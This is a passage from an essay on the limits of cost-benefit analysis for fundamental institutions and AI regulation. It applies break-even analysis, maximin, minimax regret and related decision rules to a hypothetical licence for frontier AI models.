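She is probably right about the label, but it doesn't determine what people can know about an institution's effects. When Hayek predicted that an economic system would kill much of humanity, he was claiming to know an enormous effect of an institution, and he did so without a list. North and South Korea show that such knowledge is possible. They had one language and one history until 1945, and by South Korean estimates the average income in the South is now well over twenty times as high. People can learn something about central planning from that comparison without tracing every consequence.

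Bailey turns this kind of comparison into a utilitarian method. He agrees that a choice has consequences only in combination with other people's choices, so he describes institutions as equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning on their own. Where everyone drives on the right, for example, a driver who switches to the left by herself will cause a crash, even if everyone would be safer on the left. The sensible comparison is therefore between a country that drives on the right and one that drives on the left. Bailey uses utility to rank the equilibria, and the rules of the existing one to decide what each person should do.

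Bailey insists that a lost opportunity is a cost like any other, so the losses that worried Hayek have a place in the calculation, though their size remains unknown. The two writers disagree less about the unit of comparison than about how fine a comparison anyone can make. People can rank South Korea against North Korea, but they can't use the same method to rank two well-run democracies with slightly different property laws.

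### Reforms that nobody can test

In *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, Elster argues that a government cannot resolve its uncertainty about a reform's effects through small steps or social experiments. His 1988 essay on constitutional choice explains that a reformer would have to know the long-run effects on the whole society, after subtracting the side effects and once everyone has adjusted. A trial shows her only some of the effects on a few people while they are still adjusting.

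Elster's example was the worker-owned company. The success or failure of a few such companies in a capitalist economy doesn't show what would happen if all companies were worker-owned. The few may fail because banks won't lend to them, and banks might behave differently if every company belonged to its workers. Or they may succeed because they attracted unusually committed people, who are too few to staff a whole economy.

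The people who know most may have reasons to mislead. Elster describes Soviet managers who reported less output than their factories produced so that planners wouldn't raise their quotas, and he expects similar problems wherever a central authority depends on scattered informants. More research won't necessarily help. To calculate how much evidence is worth collecting, an official would have to know the value of evidence she doesn't yet have. Elster concludes that justice should guide a society's most basic choices and that rational calculation should be secondary.

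His argument is convincing about the total long-run effects, but it applies to both options. A country that keeps its monarchy can't foresee the effects over a century any better than a country that abolishes it. So the argument gives no reason to prefer the old institution unless people have lived under it long enough to observe most of its effects. That is usually true of monarchies, but even if nobody passes a new law on AI, several companies will be racing to build more capable systems, and people haven't lived with that race long enough to observe most of its effects.

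Some large effects are also easy to predict. A government that closed its civil courts could be sure that fewer strangers would lend each other money, even if it knew nothing about its politics a hundred years later. After enough countries have tried a reform, economists can sometimes measure its long-run effect on the whole society. Finance is a good first case for testing how much can be predicted, because its rules are less fundamental than a constitution but change the system far more than a rule about car brakes.

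### The dispute over financial regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators wrote hundreds of new rules for banks and markets. The 2011 *Business Roundtable* decision showed that courts might reject rules with weak economic analysis. Lawyers and economists then argued over whether cost-benefit analysis can work for finance at all.

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, thought the effects of fundamental institutions could not be listed. In *The Empty Call for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Financial Regulation* (2014), he contrasted natural systems with constructed ones. A limit on soot doesn't change how lungs react to soot, so researchers can measure the reaction first and use it to predict the limit's effects. But a financial system consists partly of its rules. If banks have to hold more capital, some of their lending moves to firms outside the rule, new kinds of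 firm appear, and prices recorded under the old rules become a poor guide to what will happen under the new ones.

John Coates of Harvard (2015) examined how analysts might quantify the effects of six rules, including higher capital requirements for banks and the audits of companies' internal controls that Congress introduced after the Enron scandal. He judged that analysts could not produce precise, reliable figures and that their attempts amounted to "guesstimation". He argued that finance is central to the economy, that it consists of people who respond to each rule, and that the relationships analysts measure in one decade often do not hold in the next.

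Eric Posner and Glen Weyl defended cost-benefit analysis of financial regulation. They pointed out that regulators have to choose a capital requirement anyway, and that any choice implies some view of how bad a crisis would be. They also argued that financial markets produce plenty of data and that most effects are already measured in money, whereas environmental agencies have to put a price on illness and death. Early environmental analyses were crude too, but improved with practice. Posner and Weyl wanted regulators to agree on a standard figure for the cost of a crisis, much as agencies use a standard figure for the value of preventing a death.

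In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, estimated that each extra percentage point of capital, measured against a bank's risk-weighted assets, costs about 0.09 percent of GDP a year. By its average estimates, raising capital from 7 to 8 percent cuts the yearly chance of a crisis from 4.6 to 3.0 percent, while raising it from 10 to 11 percent cuts the chance only from 1.4 to 1.0 percent. The value of each reduction depends on how much output a crisis destroys.

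| Lasting damage from a crisis | Total loss, in years of GDP | Yearly benefit, 7% to 8% | Yearly benefit, 10% to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.30% of GDP | 0.08% of GDP |
| Moderate | 0.63 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| Large | 1.58 | 2.5% | 0.63% |

The first step is worth taking in every row. The second is clearly worth taking if crises do lasting damage, but falls slightly short if they do not. Posner and Weyl are therefore right that a rough calculation can settle some choices, even when economists' estimates of the main input differ by a factor of eight.

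Gordon's objection still limits the table's use. The crisis probabilities come from banks that operated under older, looser rules. If higher requirements drove half of all lending into unregulated firms, the last column might mean very little. The calculation works best for a modest change to a system that otherwise stays much the same. Neither side tried to estimate what the world gains from having banks.

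### Taxes that cancel out

Taxes raise a different problem, because analysts know the main effect but leave it out. When someone pays $100 in tax, she loses what the government gains, so a cost-benefit analysis treats the payment as a transfer, counts it as zero, and includes only the cost of filling in the forms.

*Reforming regulation* (Leiserson, 2026) gives an example of how much an analysis can leave out. In 2024, the US Treasury announced several measures against a tax avoidance strategy used by certain large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. The Trump administration later moved to reverse one of the measures. Its analysis found only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs for businesses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $100 billion covers the whole package. But if the reversed measure accounted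 for even a tenth of that sum, the analysis left out a revenue loss about sixty times as large as the saving it counted.

Under these conventions, nearly every rule that collects more tax fails, while nearly every rule that collects less passes. According to Equitable Growth's *Executive actions to reform the cost-benefit analysis of U.S. tax regulations*, the framework assumes that a tax system has no reason to exist. The same problem affects benefit programmes such as Social Security. Leiserson calculates that roughly half of the rules OIRA reviewed between 2002 and 2023 concerned taxes or transfers. He and Kathleen Bryant would exempt such rules from the White House's cost-benefit requirement, but in the passage that Speck quotes, they still want economists to study whether the compliance costs are worth bearing.

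Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, points out that the usual defence of ignoring transfers fails for the rules that carry out redistribution. The defence is that regulators should make the economy as large as possible and let Congress distribute the proceeds through taxes and benefits. But if regulators may not consider distribution when they decide who qualifies for food assistance, no one else will do so later.

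Other scholars would repair the method instead of dropping it. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Tax Regulations*, Daniel Hemel and his coauthors Nou and Weisbach propose counting revenue as a social benefit when it comes from a change in behaviour. They reason that people will spend up to a dollar to avoid a dollar of tax, so the revenue that returns when they stop is a rough measure of the effort they were wasting. Suppose a rule raises $40 million from companies that abandon an avoidance scheme and $60 million from companies that carry on as before and pay more. Hemel and his coauthors would count only the $40 million as a benefit.

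GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also sees some use in the figures. It reviewed 28 large tax rules and found that the Treasury consistently compared alternative designs, which helped make new tax benefits easier to claim. GAO thought specific estimates of costs, benefits and revenue would improve these choices further.

The repair would make the calculation for a single tax rule much less misleading, but it would still leave out what the money pays for, such as courts, schools and an army. Those benefits come from the whole tax system, as in Hume's vault, and no definite share of them belongs to any single rule. Leiserson and Bryant's example therefore supports Hume better than it supports Hayek, since the Treasury had a figure for the revenue and disregarded it by convention, not out of ignorance.

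### Measuring democracy afterwards

Economists can sometimes measure an institution's effects once many countries have adopted it. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. During that time, countries became democracies 122 times and stopped being democracies 71 times.

A simple comparison of rich democracies with poor dictatorships would mislead, because countries differ in many other ways. It would also mislead to compare each country before and after the change, because countries often become democratic during an economic slump and would have recovered anyway. The economists dealt with both problems in one equation:

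yₜ = βDₜ + γ₁yₜ₋₁ + γ₂yₜ₋₂ + γ₃yₜ₋₃ + γ₄yₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect

Here y is the logarithm of GDP per person, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier values of y control for the slump. The country effect removes every difference between countries that stays constant over time, such as geography, and the year effect removes shocks that hit all countries together.

The estimate of β was about 0.8 percent, which is the gain in the first year. Most of a gain carries over into the next year, because the four γs add up to about 0.963, so the gains accumulate to

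0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 percent

of GDP per person in the long run. The standard error is about 7 points, so the plausible range runs from about 7 to 35 percent. The economists got broadly similar results in two other ways. They gave more weight to non-democracies that closely resembled the countries about to change, and they used waves of democratisation in the surrounding region to predict which countries would change next. Investment, schooling and health seem to account for much of the gain.

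This is close to what Elster thought nobody could know, a net, long-run effect on whole societies. Estimating it took half a century of data and nearly 200 changes of regime, and the estimate covers only one outcome, GDP. GDP doesn't include the value of being able to vote a government out or criticise it without going to prison, which is why many people wanted democracy. The study also doesn't measure how one country's change affected its neighbours' wars or politics. Its result is an average over changes that took place when rich democracies dominated world trade. The founders of the first modern democracies couldn't have used this method to predict the effects, because they had no earlier cases to analyse.

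### Measuring the printing press

The printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg developed in Mainz around 1450, is a technology, but it changed religion, science and government as deeply as many institutions have. Economists had searched for its effects in national statistics and found none. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) looked for them in cities instead.

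He compared European cities that had a printing press before 1500 with similar cities that did not. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew about 60 percent faster. For example, if a city without a press grew from 10,000 to 13,000 people, a similar city with one would have grown to about 14,800. The cities with presses had not been growing faster before the press arrived, which is evidence that presses were not simply set up in cities that were already doing better.

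Printers might still have chosen cities that were already likely to grow. Dittmar therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. The early printers learned a closely guarded craft there and spread outwards, so nearby cities tended to get a press sooner for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. Cities that got a press because they were close to Mainz also grew faster.

Dittmar's method compares cities that had a printing press with cities that didn't, so it measures only the extra effect of having a press in town. Any effect that printing had everywhere cancels out, whether it was good or bad and however large it was. Because books travelled, this excludes most of what printing did for science and much of what it did for the Reformation and the religious wars that followed. Part of the measured effect may also be people who moved to the printing cities from elsewhere, which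 would be no gain for Europe as a whole.

Dittmar also had the advantage of hindsight. He knew that cities and trade would matter, and he had a record of city populations over several centuries. An official in Mainz in 1455 could reasonably have listed unemployed scribes and cheaper Bibles among the likely effects of printing, but she would have had no reason to add Protestantism or modern science.

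### Cowen and Alexander on AI

Tyler Cowen had argued that cluelessness doesn't stop people from acting on large short-run benefits. In March 2023, he wrote in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* that nobody in Gutenberg's time could have foreseen where printing would lead. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also contributed to the wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He still thinks anyone replaying history would keep the printing press.

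Cowen thinks people who try to foresee the effects of AI are in the same position. He regards every detailed future they describe, including extinction, as a remote possibility. He adds that destruction is easier to imagine than the slow process by which the parts of a new world come to work together, so people who reason about the distant future for long enough tend to become pessimists. He also argues that they can't choose to keep things as they are, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He concludes that the world should go ahead with AI.

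The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days, in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the outcome would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring. Past cases don't settle the matter, because the conclusion depends on which cases people choose to count. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, but by Alexander's account, each more intelligent human species replaced the one before it.

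Alexander is right about the inference. The record of past inventions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to write the history of an invention that killed everyone. Historians would find that humanity had survived every past invention even if several had been very dangerous. The comparison with the printing press is also weak because the wars of religion left survivors who could make peace, pass laws on toleration and enjoy the benefits of printing. Cowen's willingness to accept the bad with the good depends on a later period in which the good can arrive.

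But the reply doesn't refute all of Cowen's case. People can't foresee the effects of AI, but that gives them no more reason to expect disaster than safety. His claim that nobody can keep the present world also matters, because any analysis needs a baseline. If rival companies or countries will build advanced AI whatever one government does, an analyst should compare two futures that both contain it. Showing that they will requires evidence about those rivals, which the history of printing doesn't provide.

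### Assessing AI and assessing a rule

In some ways advanced AI resembles a fundamental institution. Its effects often come from widespread use rather than single uses. One student who has a chatbot write her essay changes almost nothing, but if all students do it, teachers and employers can no longer judge from essays who can write. A trial in one hospital can show how doctors work with a diagnostic program, but not how many people will train as doctors once every hospital has one. Like the rules of finance, AI also changes how the people around it behave, so measurements from before it spread soon become out of date.

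The effects of AI are harder to list than those of property or democracy. Those institutions developed over centuries and took different forms in different countries, so people could compare the forms and copy the ones that worked. But a company can release the same AI model to most of the world in one day. Dittmar's method would then have almost nothing to measure, because nearly all the effects would fall under *s*. AI is easier to study in another way, because it is a product. Its developers can test it before anyone else uses it, which nobody can do with a constitution.

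So nobody can list everything advanced AI will do, and any total for AI as a whole will be mostly guesses. An analysis of a single rule can still be useful. Let V be the value of everything AI will do to the world, good and bad. V cancels out when an analyst compares the world with the rule to the world without it, just like the asteroid strike that a rule on AI doesn't affect.

It cancels only if the rule does not change V. Suppose V could lie anywhere from −$100 trillion to +$100 trillion, and the rule changes the course of AI enough to shift V by 0.001 percent. Leaving out that shift creates an error of up to $1 billion in either direction, which an analysis of a $20 billion benefit can tolerate. If the rule shifts V by 1 percent, the error may reach $1 trillion, which would make the $20 billion benefit almost irrelevant.

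Rules on AI therefore vary in how well an analyst can assess them. The more a rule could change, the more Elster's and Hayek's problems apply. A requirement to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and to fix it if it does, has a fairly short list of effects, including the cost of the tests, a few weeks' delay, less help for honest biologists and a lower chance of an attack. A system of government licences for all advanced AI is closer to a new institution, and a permanent international ban would be closer still. Licensing could decide which companies survive, give officials lasting power over research, and prompt other countries to copy the system or to race ahead of it.

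Extinction is a partial exception, because it puts an end to all the other effects. If L is the value of a future in which AI kills everyone, V is now the value of AI in a future where people survive, and p is the probability of extinction, the expected value is

(1 − p)V + pL

A rule that lowers p by a small amount d and changes nothing else adds d(V − L). Nobody knows V, so the size of this benefit is unknown, but it is positive as long as survival with AI is better than extinction. An analyst can therefore know that the rule does some good without listing anything else that AI will do. To judge whether the benefit justifies the cost, she still needs an estimate of d and at least a lower limit for V − L.

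## Deciding without a complete sum

An analyst who can't estimate how much a rule would reduce the chance of extinction can instead calculate the smallest reduction that would justify the rule's cost. This method, break-even analysis, is one of several that economists and philosophers have proposed for decisions where some outcomes or probabilities are unknown. The methods can lead to different conclusions about the same rule. Suppose, for example, that the US government is considering a licence for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Companies would have to satisfy officials that a model was safe enough before training it, and the rule would cost Americans $10 billion in total.

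### Working backwards from the cost

The United States has about 340 million people. If the value of a statistical life is $13 million, the licence covers its cost by preventing about 769 expected deaths:

$10 billion / $13 million ≈ 769

769 / 340 million ≈ 2.3 in a million

So the rule's benefits cover its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone in the country dying by at least about 2.3 in a million. The cost is about $29 per American, and the change in each person's risk is small enough to use the value of a statistical life, which doesn't apply to large changes in risk. If the deaths would come ten years after the spending, discounting at 7 percent raises the break-even reduction to about 4.4 in a million.

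This looks easy to achieve under published forecasts. Even at the 0.12 percent forecast by FRI's sceptical group, the licence would have to remove only one part in 530 of the risk, if all of that risk were extinction. At the AI Impacts median of 10 percent, one part in 44,000 would be enough. But someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million should reject the licence even if it would eliminate the risk.

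The calculation doesn't show that the licence would cut the risk. If officials can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, they will license both. The licence might also raise another risk. If it lowered the chance of a fatal accident at an American company by 5 in a million but raised the chance of one at a less careful foreign rival by 3 in a million, the net cut would be 2 in a million, and the licence would fail the cost-benefit test. If the licence delayed a new medicine and 769 people died waiting for it, the cost would double, and so would the cut in risk needed to break even.

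### Sunstein's case and Farber's doubts

In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) defends break-even analysis with cases he knew from government. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars. It expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, but could price only $265 million to $396 million of the benefits. It went ahead because of benefits it hadn't priced, such as sparing parents the lifelong anguish of having run over their own child. Sunstein calculates that, on most reasonable assumptions, costs exceeded the priced benefits by at least $200 million. In a break-even analysis, the department would have asked whether the unpriced benefits were worth that much.

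He suggests that agencies look first for a lower or upper limit on the benefit, and then for something similar that already has a price. If they find neither, they should state what would have to be true for the rule to be worth its cost.

The method works best when analysts can put bounds on the costs and benefits. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. The rule should go ahead, even though nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, a government shouldn't ban a technology that does $500 million of harm and at least $600 million of good. The AI licence passes if analysts can defend a cut in risk of at least 3 in a million. If they can say only that the cut lies between 0.1 and 100 in a million, the break-even point falls inside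 the range, and Sunstein accepts that the method can't decide such cases.

Daniel Farber doubts that agencies can reliably set the highest and lowest plausible values. They turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to give a best estimate, and he sees no reason to expect them to estimate the limits any better. Colleagues who think alike may settle on too narrow a range, and everyone then ignores whatever lies outside it.

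Farber also distrusts the comparisons. Sunstein thought it would be hard to value a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life, which agencies then priced at $9 million. Farber replies that the $9 million measures the extra pay workers want for taking small risks, and that slightly cleaner water in a large lake could easily be worth more than that to the people who fish there.

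An agency that uses a pass-or-fail test can also stop looking for a better option once one passes. The Justice Department's standards against prison rape passed their break-even test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter ones, but the department refused. The AI licence could have the opposite problem and be too broad. Suppose the full version cuts the risk by 5 in a million, which is worth about $22 billion, for a net benefit of $12 billion. A narrower licence that costs $2 billion and cuts the risk by 4 in a million would also pass, but with a larger net benefit of $16 billion.

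Farber points out that nobody has shown that break-even analysis improves agencies' decisions. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes the method unless it draws effort away from measuring benefits. That diversion of effort is the main danger with the licence, because the break-even figure takes a minute to calculate, while finding out how many dangerous models the officials would catch could take years.

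### Maximin

An analyst who can't defend any range could leave probabilities out altogether. Maximin tells her to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls gave three conditions under which this is sensible:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
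3. The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances and thought it most convincing when all three conditions hold fully. He used it to argue for his principles of justice. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the same conditions to defend precaution. In his example, option A leads to either winning $100 or getting shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should choose B, because A's extra $50 matters little compared with getting shot.

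Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions, since the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. He added a fourth condition, that the feared outcome must be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that others have proposed similar limits, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement", so that people don't have to guard against every imaginable catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures people's intuitions about caution. It argues that several practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong.

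Sunstein sees serious problems with maximin if eliminating the worst case would be very costly, would sacrifice large benefits, or would create new risks of unknown probability. People hardly need a rule to justify buying protection that costs a dollar. But if protection is expensive, a country facing twenty possible catastrophes might spend everything it has on the first and have nothing left for lesser harms that are almost certain to happen. The lost benefits could include what he calls "miracles", such as cheap, nutritious crops for people who are short of food. The precaution may also have a terrible worst case of its own. The licence, for example, might let a reckless rival take the lead.

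A more common complaint is that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with a drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of harming millions. Maximin would keep the drug off the market. Sunstein thinks the complaint doesn't apply, because maximin is meant for cases without probabilities and the drug has one. He is right about Rawls's version of the rule, but officials can usually say whether the probability of a danger is closer to 0.001 percent or to 10 percent.

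### Whether AI meets the conditions

Human extinction clearly meets the third condition. Whether the first is met is more doubtful. Sunstein asks what basis anyone could have for putting the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years at 10 percent instead of 60 percent, but he also thinks regulators rarely lack probabilities altogether. Forecasts of 0.12 percent and 20 percent from two groups that considered each other's arguments are weak evidence, but they make some figures harder to defend than others.

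Whether people would lose little by forgoing the gains depends on what the gains are and how much of them the policy would sacrifice. The licence costs each American $29 and causes some delay. A permanent ban would give up everything advanced AI might bring. In Jones's growth model, with a relative risk aversion of 2, people who are already comfortable would gain little from unlimited wealth but a great deal from longer lives. A patient with an incurable cancer has no acceptable minimum to fall back on and would care a great deal about a cure. The second condition holds reasonably well for the licence but fails for a ban if AI would bring large advances in medicine.

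Rawls's chooser can also be sure of getting the minimum, but nobody has that assurance with AI. Requiring a licence in one country leaves some chance that officials approve a dangerous model or that a company abroad builds one. Phillips-Robins makes this point about pandemics, where every policy reduces the danger without eliminating it. If extinction is the worst outcome with or without the licence, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

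Sunstein would keep part of the idea behind maximin but not apply it as a strict rule. He compares two options, one with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, the other with a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That is a good choice if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but a poor one if that difference is trivial and the gain from 10 to 15 is large. Officials can often judge such differences without probabilities, so he regards weighing them as a rough kind of cost-benefit analysis. He concludes that strong measures against a possible catastrophe are reasonable where it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI as an example. The case for precaution is therefore stronger when delay has little quasi-option value.

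### Minimax regret

Maximin also gives odd results when a precaution might not work. Suppose the licence is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion but that most people would survive. The licence might prevent the catastrophe, prove unnecessary, or fail. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best possible result in the same situation. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The amounts in this table are in billions of dollars.

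| Situation | Result with licence | Result without | Regret with licence | Regret without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The licence prevents the catastrophe | −10 | −10,000 | 0 | 9,990 |
| No catastrophe happens either way | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The catastrophe happens either way | −10,010 | −10,000 | 10 | 0 |

A decision-maker using maximin would reject the licence, because the worst outcome is to pay for it and suffer the catastrophe anyway. One using minimax regret would choose it, because its maximum regret is a wasted $10 billion, compared with $9,990 billion for doing nothing.

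The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts an example of the same pattern from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Adding iron acetate to a dying lake might save it, might be unnecessary or might be useless, and it would harm the animals that drink there. Under maximin, the lake should be left alone, and Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice because the treatment could make the worst case worse. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret, which also counts missed benefits. Maximin would reject the licence merely because it might fail, and the same reasoning would reject lifeboats, so minimax regret gives the more sensible answer here.

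But the rule's answer can change if someone adds a row. Suppose the licence might itself cause the catastrophe by letting a reckless rival take the lead. Then the result is −10,010 with the licence and 0 without it, so the largest regret with the licence becomes 10,010. That is slightly more than the 9,990 without it, so the rule now rejects the licence. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it does this even if the new situation is a thousand times less likely than the one in which the licence works. An opponent could defeat almost any precaution by describing one more way it could go wrong.

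Farber describes a compromise called α-maxmin for cases where experts disagree about probabilities. The analyst calculates each option's expected result under the most pessimistic and most optimistic forecasts, then takes a weighted average. Suppose the licence cuts the risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If the pessimistic forecast puts the starting risk at 20 percent, the licence lowers the expected loss from $2,000 billion to $1,810 billion, including its own cost. If the optimistic forecast puts it at 0.12 percent, the licence raises the expected loss from $12 billion to about $21 billion. The licence gives the lower weighted average loss if the pessimistic forecast gets a weight above 4.4 percent.

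This is less sensitive to one far-fetched story, but somebody has to choose the weight, which reflects how pessimistic the decision-maker is and perhaps a hunch about who is right. In practice, the weight is hard to distinguish from a 4.4 percent probability that the pessimists are right. The calculation also shows that the result of maximin depends on what the analyst applies it to. Using maximin, she rejected the licence when she compared outcomes, but she would accept it if she compared expected losses under the worst forecast.

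### Numbers with written reasons

Phillips-Robins, who used the Dutch book argument to defend the use of probabilities, doesn't want agencies to rely on them alone. He thinks calculations about extinction can give such strange results that officials should treat the results as signs of the direction policy should take. His 2022 proposal would have amended Circular A-4 to require both a quantitative analysis and a written case that is convincing on its own.

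The amendment aims to stop agencies from approving a risky action without considering its effect on catastrophes, and to stop reviewers from demanding impossible precision from a measure meant to prevent one. Agencies would also be asked to keep a register of catastrophic risks and not to dismiss a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. A separate executive order would require them to report to OIRA on these risks every year.

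The agency would publish the licence's break-even figure and its own range for how much the licence would actually reduce the risk. It would also explain which dangerous abilities its tests can detect, what a company would do if refused a licence, and how other governments would probably respond. An engineer can judge whether the tests would work, even though nobody can check a probability of 2.3 in a million against experience.

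Courts can enforce a duty to explain. Farber cites a decision that set aside the approval of new railway lines to coal mines, partly because the agency hadn't discussed the air pollution from burning the extra coal. The court held that an agency must discuss an effect whose nature it can foresee, even if it can't foresee the extent. A licensing agency that ignored the chance of driving developers abroad could lose in court on similar grounds.

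The proposal is less useful when the numbers and the written reasons conflict. Suppose the licence passes only because of a tiny chance of preventing extinction, and the written case is weak. Phillips-Robins would have officials reconsider the numbers, but he doesn't say when they should abandon the rule. An agency can also easily slant written arguments towards what it already wants. Farber suggests letting Congress settle close cases in advance, as it arguably did when it told the EPA to include a margin of safety in its air quality standards. A law on AI could likewise require the licensing agency to favour safety when the balance is unclear.

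### Keeping cost-benefit analysis for ordinary rules

Susan Rose-Ackerman would not ask for a cost-benefit analysis of the licence, because she excludes problems that could end in catastrophic and irreversible harm, whenever it might come. She would require an analysis only if a rule corrects a market failure, has effects of more than $100 million a year, and regulates companies that are small relative to the economy. Most of the effects must also come within fifty years, or a later government must be able to reverse the policy. NHTSA's braking rule meets these conditions. Without the exclusion, the licence might qualify too. It corrects a market failure, because AI companies wouldn't bear most of the losses from a catastrophe, and $10 billion is only about 0.03 percent of a year's American GDP. A fatal accident with AI could also happen well within fifty years.

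An analyst can use the price of cement to estimate the cost of a dam, because one dam hardly changes the price. But she can't take prices and interest rates as given when a policy affects whether there will be an economy. Rose-Ackerman treats such a policy as a question of what people today owe to later generations. Economists could still look for the cheapest way to reach a goal, but elected officials would have to choose the goal.

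This restriction makes sense for a permanent ban on advanced AI, where the result depends on the unknown value of everything AI would do. It is less convincing for a $10 billion licence. Officials who approve the licence on moral grounds still have to decide whether the $10 billion would be better spent on preventing pandemics, and the break-even figure helps them compare the two. Rose-Ackerman also doesn't say how officials should choose once they have put the calculation aside. Phillips-Robins objects on political grounds that cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched in Washington that an attempt to replace it would probably fail.

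Sunstein concedes that a few decisions may be beyond his method too. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described choices that change people's values so deeply that they can't use their present values to judge the result. People who face such a choice "opt", and Sunstein thinks governments occasionally have to do the same. Building machines more capable than people could be such a choice, but a testing requirement that officials can repeal next year is not.

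### What still has to go on the list

Each approach needs less information than a full cost-benefit analysis, but none works without a list.

| Approach | What the analyst must list | What a missing outcome can do |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even analysis | The rule's costs and side effects, and the value of the harm it might prevent | Move the break-even point |
| Maximin | The worst outcome of each option, in order of badness | Change the choice if it is worse than the worst one listed |
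| Minimax regret | Every situation in which the options differ greatly, with amounts | Reverse the choice if it creates a larger regret |
| Numbers with written reasons | The main effects, ranges for their probabilities, and how each would come about | Mislead readers until someone points it out |
| Rose-Ackerman's restriction | How large, lasting and reversible the effects could be | Send the rule to the wrong procedure |

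Maximin requires the shortest list of outcomes, only the worst one for each option, but the worst outcome of a new technology is often the hardest to identify. Gardiner's fourth condition shortens the list further by excluding unrealistic outcomes. Phillips-Robins objects that officials can't decide which outcomes are realistic without some idea of how probable they are, so maximin would still require the probabilities it was supposed to avoid.

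These approaches can do little about an outcome that nobody has thought of, as chlorofluorocarbons show. The refrigerants they replaced could poison people or catch fire if they leaked. An official who applied maximin in 1930 would have compared the worst known effects of each and chosen the new chemicals, which seemed harmless, as the cautious option.
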